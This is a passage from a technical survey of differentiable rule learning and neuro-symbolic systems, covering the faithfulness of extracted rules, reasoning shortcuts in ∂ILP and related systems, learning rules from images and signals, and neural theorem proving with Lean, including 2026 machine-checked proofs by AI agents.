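The next table compares the trained models with their extracted rules, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Ranked first, model | Ranked first, rules | Mean reciprocal rank, model | Mean reciprocal rank, rules |
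|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kinship | 73.5% | 61.7% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 87.8% | 71.2% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The model's two measures are inconsistent with each other, but both fell substantially after extraction. Results also varied more between runs. On Family, the standard deviation of the share ranked first rose from 0.67 to 4.75 percentage points. None of the extraction methods tested worked best for every rule, so the paper suggests searching for the best extraction instead of using a fixed method.

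This test measures accuracy, not soundness or completeness. A model and its rules could be equally accurate and still make different predictions. The test also used GLIDR's own inference procedure to run the extracted rules. That procedure can accept false conclusions when a rule contains a loop, so an exact prover might give different results.

### When a user can rely on the printed rules

Users can treat the rules extracted from max-Neural-LP and MMDRUM as a full description of the model. With Neural LP and DRUM, they can trust each extracted rule if the extraction threshold is high enough, but the model may also behave in ways that no extracted rule describes. For example, someone checking a lending model for discrimination could find no discriminatory rule even though the model discriminates.

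Both faithfulness papers leave ∂ILP to future work, and no comparable proof covers it. Judging from its design, the printed program is probably reliable if the facts are exact and one pair of rules per predicate has practically all the probability. Each round is then ordinary forward chaining, so the program and the model should agree if they run for the same number of rounds. If the probability remains divided, it is safer to compare the two on the user's own data.

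If a printed NTP rule has a confidence of 0.74, the full prover gives a score of at least 0.74 to any fact that the rule derives directly from stored facts. But the printed rules leave out the shortcuts that the NTP uses to prove facts without any rule.

Another option is to predict with rules in their final form throughout training. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) does this with FLARE, which learns mainly from tables of data. FLARE chooses one condition for each place in a rule and predicts with the resulting rules. It uses a smooth mixture of conditions only to calculate the gradient. There is no separate extraction step, so the printed rules and their weights are the model.

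However, each FLARE rule only adds points to a class or subtracts them, and FLARE predicts the class with the highest total. In one example, more than 30 rules contribute to the prediction of one person's income. The weights matter a great deal, since random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested. A reader could therefore learn little about the predictions from a list of these rules without their weights.

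Even faithful rules can mislead a reader about which rules matter. In the Florentine network from *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, some rules pass on influence from families that influence never reaches. Adding or removing such a rule doesn't change the derived facts, so a reader can't infer anything about how influence spread from the rule's presence in a printed program.

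## Learning rules from images and raw signals

In most of the experiments so far, a person supplied the facts as symbols. If the facts come from images, a neural network has to produce them, and it normally needs a label for every object it must recognise. Differentiable inference may reduce this need, because backpropagation can carry the error from a wrong conclusion back through the rules and facts to the network.

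∂ILP can use a neural network's output directly because its initial valuation accepts any value between 0 and 1. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's tasks, the input is an image of a handwritten digit and the label is 1 if the digit is even. If a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being a 2, 0.1 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 5, these become the values of image(2), image(4) and image(5), alongside exact background facts such as zero(0) and succ(0, 1). ∂ILP learned the rule target ← image(X), even(X). It defined "even" in terms of "odd", as it had with symbolic data.

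Once forward chaining has derived even(2), the rule gives the target a value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the label is 1, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and its derivative with respect to image(2) is −1/0.8 = −1.25. A gradient step would therefore raise the value that a trainable classifier assigns to image(2). image(4) gets no gradient from this derivation, because ∂ILP keeps only the largest product.

### Comparing digits that never appeared together

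Evans and Grefenstette ran ten image tasks. In the hardest one they describe, the input is two images and the label is 1 if the left number is less than the right one. Here is one learned program, with readable names for the invented predicates:

```
target ← image2(X), above_left(X)
above_left(X) ← image1(Y), less(Y, X)
less(X, Y) ← succ(X, Y)
less(X, Y) ← less(Z, Y), less(X, Z)
```

To test generalisation, they withheld some pairs of digits from training. If the pair (2, 4) was withheld, no training example had a 2 on the left and a 4 on the right. The baseline was a small neural network that received the classifier's outputs for both images. It solved the task reliably when it had seen every pair, but got worse as more pairs were withheld. ∂ILP still did well without 70 of the 100 ordered pairs. A run counted as successful at 96% accuracy, because the classifier was right about 98% of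 single images and 0.98² is 0.96. Some ∂ILP runs failed however many pairs were withheld, because of their random starting weights.

∂ILP received the succ facts, which give the order of the digits, and a template with two invented predicates. The baseline neural network received neither, so it had to learn the order from the labels.

The experiment also did not test whether errors in the conclusions can train the classifier, because Evans and Grefenstette had already trained it on labelled digits and frozen its weights. They wrote the mapping from the classifier's outputs to atoms by hand, using their knowledge that each image shows exactly one digit.

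### Reading every digit backwards

In further experiments, the researchers replaced the hand-made mapping with a trainable layer on top of the classifier's last hidden layer. The system had to learn which symbol stood for which digit from the task labels alone. It learned only as much of this mapping as each task required. When the task was to recognise 0, it mapped images of 0 to the symbol 0 and spread all other images over many symbols. When the task was to decide whether two digits were the same, it gave each digit its own symbol, but it might use the symbol 2 for images of 1 and the symbol 1 for images of 2.

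For the predecessor task, the system read each digit n as 9 − n and still answered correctly. Suppose that the label is 1 if the right image shows the number just before the left one. Two combinations of a reading and a rule then fit:

```
n read as n:      target ← image1(X), image2(Y), succ(Y, X)
n read as 9 − n:  target ← image1(X), image2(Y), succ(X, Y)
```

| Left, right | Label | Correct reading | Reversed reading |
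|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 | 1 | succ(6, 7): true | succ(2, 3): true |
| 6, 7 | 0 | succ(7, 6): false | succ(3, 2): false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | succ(0, 1): true | succ(8, 9): true |
| 8, 5 | 0 | succ(5, 8): false | succ(1, 4): false |

If the images show a and b, the second rule checks whether 9 − b is one more than 9 − a. This holds exactly when b is one less than a, which is also when the label is 1. The two combinations therefore agree on all 100 pairs and have the same loss, so more training pairs would not help.

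The mistake shows only when someone reuses the symbols or reads the rule. A program that added the digits 7 and 6 with these symbols would get 2 + 3 = 5. Under the learned rule, taken at face value, the right number is one more than the left, which is the opposite of the task.

The reversal is possible because the system learns both the rule and the reading. If a person had specified the first rule in advance, only the correct reading would fit, because each digit's symbol would have to be one higher than the symbol before it, from 0 to 9. A single labelled digit would also rule out the reversed reading, because 9 − n never equals n for a whole number.

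### Reasoning shortcuts

Later research calls such solutions reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines them as solutions that fit the training labels as well as possible but give the concepts the wrong meaning. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has to stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. It can make perfect decisions in training while classifying pedestrians as red lights. If an ambulance reuses the same concepts with an added rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive into pedestrians.

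Shortcuts exist whenever a wrong reading of the inputs still leads to the right label for every case in the training data. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the readings that fit the training data, and they identify four factors that determine the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the network's design.

For instance, suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is whether the digits differ. A network that processes both images together can classify (0, 0) as (0, 0) or (1, 1), because both mean "same". Each of the other three pairs also has two possible readings, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations of readings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The next table applies the main remedies to this example.

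| Remedy | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Label the digits in one of the four pairs | 8 |
| Add a second task: are both digits 1? | 4 |
| Require the reading to preserve enough to reconstruct the images | 4 |
| Read each image separately | 2 |
| Read each image separately and add the second task | 1 |

With separate reading alone, the remaining shortcut swaps 0 and 1 in both images, much like the reversal of the ten digits.

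The same reasoning explains why DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums. It used one network to read each image separately. When both images show the same digit x, the sum is 2x, so the network has to read x correctly to get the sum right. Without such constraints, a network could read every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2, an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026).

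Changing the type of continuous logic is unlikely to prevent shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that softening the rules usually preserves all the solutions that fit the labels, including the unintended ones. Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets, and they found no widely applicable remedy. Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it brings back the work that end-to-end training was supposed to avoid.

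The problem is worse for systems like ∂ILP that also learn the rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) found that shortcuts were very frequent in this setting. Only contrastive learning helped, and only partly. This method trains a network to represent similar inputs alike and different inputs differently.

When the rules are fixed, a program can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a logic solver to list all the wrong readings that a set of constraints allows, then adds constraints until no wrong readings remain. It traces shortcuts to symmetries, such as swapping 0 and 1. But some shortcuts are not symmetries, such as ∂ILP's reading in the zero task, which merged nine digits instead of swapping them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*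 (2026) examines when symmetries account for the alternative readings.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one atom. On variants of the MNIST digits, this significantly reduced shortcuts compared with methods based on soft probability distributions. It would not by itself prevent the network from reading each digit n as 9 − n, because that reading also gives every digit its own symbol.

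### Rules about recognised objects

αILP, a successor to ∂ILP for more complex images, avoids most of this problem by training the recogniser first, on labelled objects. An object detector finds the objects in a scene, and a converter turns its output into atoms with values, such as color(obj1, red) at 0.9. The system then finds candidate rules by top-down search and learns their weights by gradient descent, as Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto's system for lists did.

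Like ∂ILP, αILP needs a lot of memory. Its main array has a place for every combination of a ground atom and a ground rule (a rule with constants in place of its variables). Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, replaced the array with a graph. Their system, NEUMANN, has one node for each ground atom and one for each ground rule, with links only between a rule and its own atoms. Take this rule for scenes that contain a red cube:

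```
positive(X) ← in(O, X), color(O, red), shape(O, cube)
```

If an object is in the scene with value 1, red with value 0.9, and a cube with value 0.8, the rule's node multiplies these values to get 0.72. It then passes 0.72 times the rule's weight to the node for positive(scene), which combines the results from all its rules with a smooth maximum.

NEUMANN also searches for rules faster than αILP, which tests candidates one at a time. NEUMANN gives all the candidates the same weight and computes the gradient of the loss for all the weights at once. It scores each rule by how much its weight should rise to reduce the loss, then samples rules by score and refines them.

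Shindo and colleagues tested both systems on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured shapes that either follow a hidden rule or break it. Each pattern had 20,000 training images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| System | Two pairs | Two objects close together | Red triangle near a different object | Five objects in a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 50.0 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 50.6 |
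| Object detector with a neural network | 99.0 | 72.9 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| αILP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NEUMANN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second baseline used the same kind of pretrained detector, so object recognition does not fully explain the logic systems' lead. But the logic systems also had predefined predicates for relations that define some of the patterns, such as "close by" and "in a line".

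CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of artificial 3D scenes, contains a deliberate false clue. Every image in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in the training and validation images but can be any colour in the test images. A convolutional network's accuracy over all classes fell from 99.6% on the validation images to 70.3% on the test images. On the same test images, αILP scored 97.5%, NEUMANN scored 97.4%, and the best neural baseline, which had extra supervision on its explanations, scored 91.3%. The learned rule for the class did not mention colour. A longer rule that also required the cube to be grey would have fitted the training images too, but the search started with short rules and lengthened them only if validation accuracy was too low.

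How much memory the graph saves depends on the task. The graph was 76% of the size of αILP's array for the task with two objects close together, but only 3% for the red triangle task. The questions in the largest test were about imagined changes to a scene, such as which colour would be second from the left if the grey object were removed. There were 149,162 ground atoms and 1,103,954 ground rules. An array of all combinations would have about 165 billion entries, while the graph has about 1.25 million nodes. αILP ran out of memory, while NEUMANN answered 98% to 99% of the questions correctly. Shindo and colleagues supplied the rules for this test, but in a separate experiment NEUMANN learned list operations, including deleting and sorting, from example images.

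### Symbols from clusters

Other systems try to find the symbols without labels, by grouping similar inputs. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, apply this idea to signals such as heart recordings. Their system, NeurRL, cuts a signal into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a vector. It then assigns each vector to a cluster with a softmax over distances:

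share of cluster k = e^(−αd_k) / (sum of e^(−αd) over all clusters)

Here d_k is the mean squared difference between the vector and the centre of cluster k, and α is 1,000. If the two nearest centres have d = 0.010 and d = 0.012, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. A wider gap gives the nearest cluster almost the whole share, but the function still has gradients. Each cluster becomes a pattern, and the rules state which patterns occur in which parts of the signal. Training jointly minimises the errors in classification, clustering and reconstructing the pieces.

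On a heart dataset, one rule NeurRL learned was that a signal is positive if it falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. Of the signals that matched this rule, 83% were positive, and the rule matched 89% of all positive signals. A person has to name the patterns "falling" and "rising" by looking at the pieces of signal in each cluster, because NeurRL does not name them.

Across 13 datasets, NeurRL's network had a mean accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 85.9% for SSSL, the best baseline, which classifies signals by characteristic pieces. The rules extracted from the network reached only 84.2%. On five datasets, Gao and colleagues also compared joint training with ordinary clustering done in advance. Joint training gave more accurate rules on four and was faster on all five. This is some evidence that training on errors in the rules' conclusions can improve the symbols.

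NeurRL's rules describe parts of a single input, not relations such as "less than". *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to relations between images. Its system, γILP, receives facts such as succ(image 1, image 2) but no digit labels. A pretrained encoder turns the images into vectors. γILP then groups the vectors into ten clusters, replaces each image with its cluster, and learns rules over the clusters.

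γILP found complete rules for four of ∂ILP's number tasks: predecessor, odd, even and less-than. For Fizz and Buzz it learned only that 0 belongs, because without invented predicates the rules need four and six variables, too many for the time limit. GPT-5 found complete rules for all six from the same kind of data, even though random strings replaced the names of the relations.

Even without digit labels, the supplied facts identify every digit once the images are clustered correctly. If one cluster contains the image marked as zero, and a succ fact leads from that cluster to another, the second cluster must be 1. However, someone had to know the digits to write those facts.

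Kandinsky patterns are a harder test because γILP is not given the relations between the shapes. It learns rules with unnamed predicates, and a language model then suggests names based on the shapes in the relevant clusters. Gao and colleagues used 30 training images and 30 test images per pattern. The table gives the highest accuracy from ten runs, which overstates the typical accuracy of systems whose results vary between runs.

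| System | Two pairs | At least one red object | At least one triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| γILP | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RIPPER, with the same type of encoder | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Image network (vision transformer) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

RIPPER, a symbolic rule learner from 1995, matched γILP on two patterns when given clusters of image vectors as input. On the third, γILP led by one or two test images. Most of the success on the two easier patterns therefore seems to come from the encoder and the clusters.

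Letting the clusters change during training improved γILP's accuracy on two of the three patterns, but its final rule for "two pairs" was incomplete. The pattern requires one pair of objects with the same shape and different colours, and another pair with the same shape and the same colour. The rule required only the first pair, so it also accepted images that lacked the second.

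## Differentiating through proofs versus training a guide for an exact prover

Rocktäschel and Riedel hoped to apply the NTP to mathematical theorems as well as knowledge bases. Proving theorems is much harder, because a single bad step invalidates a proof, whereas completing a knowledge base only requires ranking true facts above false ones. For example, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. According to the AI company Anthropic, Wiles spent a year repairing it.

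### Why soft matching does not suit mathematics

Mathematics needs function terms, such as s(s(0)) for the number 2, and there are infinitely many of them. The NTP learns a separate vector for each symbol and builds its whole network before training, so it cannot represent a term that first appears during a proof. Rocktäschel called support for function terms an "open question" in 2017.

A network could compute a vector for each new term from the vectors of its parts, but soft matching would still give high scores to false statements. Suppose that 4 and 5 have vectors 0.1 apart because they play similar roles. Given the fact sum(2, 2, 4), the NTP would score sum(2, 2, 5) at 0.90. A near match is often a useful guess in a knowledge base, but in mathematics, treating 4 and 5 as equal makes every number equal to 0, since subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1 and multiplying by n gives 0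 = n.

Long proofs make the scores even less useful. If each of 1,000 steps has a similarity of 0.99, their product is about 0.00004. Their minimum is still 0.99, even though every step is slightly wrong. Only a score of exactly 1 would amount to a proof, and ordinary unification can find exact matches without any vectors.

The NTP also tries every rule, which is infeasible with a library of tens of thousands of theorems. Rocktäschel suggested training a model to select promising rules instead. The systems that later succeeded in mathematics used a similar design but kept the logic exact.

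### A network proposes and a checker decides

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user starts from a goal and applies tactics, which are commands that replace a goal with subgoals. Proving all the subgoals proves the goal, as in backward chaining. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example, the theorem that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k for whole numbers.

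| Goal | Tactic | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| n + k ≤ m + k, assuming n ≤ m | Induction on k | The next two goals |
| n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | Use the assumption n ≤ m | Nothing |
| n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, assuming n + k ≤ m + k | Rewrite with a library theorem that removes the 1 from both sides | n + k ≤ m + k |
| n + k ≤ m + k, with the same assumption | Use the assumption | Nothing |

A neural network can take over the user's part:

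1. The network reads the goal as text and writes several possible tactics.
2. Lean tries each one, rejects those that do not apply, and returns the subgoals for the rest.
3. The program repeats this for the subgoals until none remain or it runs out of time.
4. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the result.
5. The goals and tactics from accepted proofs become training examples for the network.

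In another version, the network writes a whole proof before the checker sees any of it.

Suppose the network gives "induction on k" a probability of 0.2 for the first goal, and the tactic leads to a proof that Lean accepts. The network's loss on this training example is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Gradient descent might raise the probability to 0.3, which lowers the loss to 1.20. Training differentiates only the network that generated the tactic. Lean's acceptance or rejection of a proof determines which examples to train on, so it doesn't need a derivative.

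Function terms are no longer an obstacle, because the network reads and writes them as text and the checker handles them exactly. In Metamath, another proof system, the only rule is string substitution. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, a prover can use a theorem that A = C follows from A = B and C = B. Replacing A with 2 + 2, B with 2 + (1 + 1) and C with 4 leaves two equations to prove. A bad substitution wastes time by leaving an unprovable subgoal, but it cannot make 2 + 2 = 5 a theorem.

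### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues' system has a policy model that proposes tactics and a critic that estimates the chance of proving a goal. The search repeatedly picks a promising partial proof, expands its open goals with new tactics, and updates its estimates.

A solved goal has the value 1, and a goal for which the prover has rejected every proposed tactic has the value 0. The critic supplies a value for any other open goal. Since a proof must solve every subgoal, the search multiplies their values. If one tactic leaves two subgoals with values 0.9 and 0.5, its value is 0.45, so a tactic that leaves one subgoal with value 0.6 looks better. But if the search solves the subgoal valued at 0.5, the first tactic's value rises to 0.9.

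This is the same product that differentiable logic uses for "and", and it makes the same doubtful assumption that the subgoals are independent. The assumption does less harm here because the values only guide the search, and even a value of 0.99 doesn't count as a proof.

The search is still difficult. A tactic can leave a subgoal that is impossible to prove, and the system may spend much of its time trying to prove it, whereas a weak move in chess need not lose the game. The system also can't list every possible tactic, because there are infinitely many. Lean's tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs, so Lample and colleagues ran the kernel after every step.

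After training on human proofs, the system proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f, the best earlier system. Lample and colleagues then trained it on its own attempts at the theorems it had not proved, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The second figure does not measure performance on unseen theorems, because this training used the test statements. The system was not given their proofs, though, and Metamath checked every proof it found. With a similar amount of computation, the system also raised the best result on miniF2F-curriculum, a Lean benchmark, from 31% to 42%.

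### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and has about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents filled in and formalised a published version of Wiles's argument.

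The agents used a general-purpose research model, and their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a theorem from other statements that still lacked proofs, and those statements became tasks for other agents. This is backward chaining again. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems. Agents also checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had argued about but not worked out.

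Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, so theorems it marked "proved" could in principle have depended on each other in a circle, like the looping query in the "connected" example. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the entire proof as one Lean project. A second tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof.

OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. The conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on 26 October.

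*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's methods for another theorem in more detail. It reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved the problem, and that they had a stored copy of the internet and could run code. Staff passed useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Here, as with local smoothing, the formal proof came after the written one, whereas HyperTree Proof Search used the checker at every step.

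The proposers have also become less specialised. OpenAI attributed an earlier result, on the unit distance problem in geometry, to a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching proof strategies.

Neither Anthropic's account of Fermat's Last Theorem nor OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes mentions a differentiable prover, and there is no evidence that one contributed to local smoothing. The accounts describe how agents wrote proofs and how Lean checked them, but not how the companies trained the models, so it is unclear whether the training data included checked proofs.

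An exact checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

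The checker can also contain a mistake. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Checking proofs with a second, independently written checker such as nanoda reduces this risk.

### Language models that write logic programs

Rule learning can divide the work in the same way. A language model reads the facts and examples and writes a complete program. Ordinary forward chaining derives the program's conclusions, and the learner returns any errors to the model for another attempt. This avoids ∂ILP's tables of candidate rules, and the model can use recursion, invented predicates and function symbols without a template.

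GPT-5 solved all six number tasks in the γILP experiments, which suggests that language models can be strong proposers. However, these are familiar puzzles. Random strings hid the relation names, but a model might still recognise a chain of numbers that starts at zero.

An exact check also proves much less in rule learning than in mathematics. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but forward chaining can only show that a program fits the available examples, as the wrong program for Buzz would. If some labels are wrong, even the correct program will not fit perfectly, so the checker needs a cost function like MaxSynth's.

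### What gradients through inference still provide

Exact checking needs definite facts. If the facts come from a neural network that reads images, a wrong conclusion doesn't reveal which image the network misread. Differentiable inference can estimate how much the network's reading of each image contributed to the error.

Suppose two images show digits that add up to 7. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 2, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 4. The most likely reading, 3 and 5, adds up to 8. An exact checker would reject that reading and return no other information.

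Two readings give the right sum: 3 and 4, with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and 2 and 5, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability of the correct sum is therefore 0.42. Its derivatives show how each reading could change it:

| Image | Reading | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.9 |
| First | 3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 4 | 0.6 |
| Second | 5 | 0.4 |

Training pushes the prediction for the first image strongly from 3 towards 2, because the network assigns a fairly high probability to the second image being a 5. It pushes the prediction for the second image only slightly towards 4. The network learns about both images from one label for the sum of their digits.

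The alternative is to sample definite readings and reward those that pass the check. This works only if correct readings are sampled often enough, which is why DeepProofLog failed to learn 100-digit addition from sampled proofs.

The two designs can also work together. A language model could propose the rules, an exact checker could test them on symbolic examples, and gradients through the chosen rules could then train the network that reads the images. Fixing the rules first would rule out some reasoning shortcuts, such as the reversed digits in ∂ILP's predecessor task.
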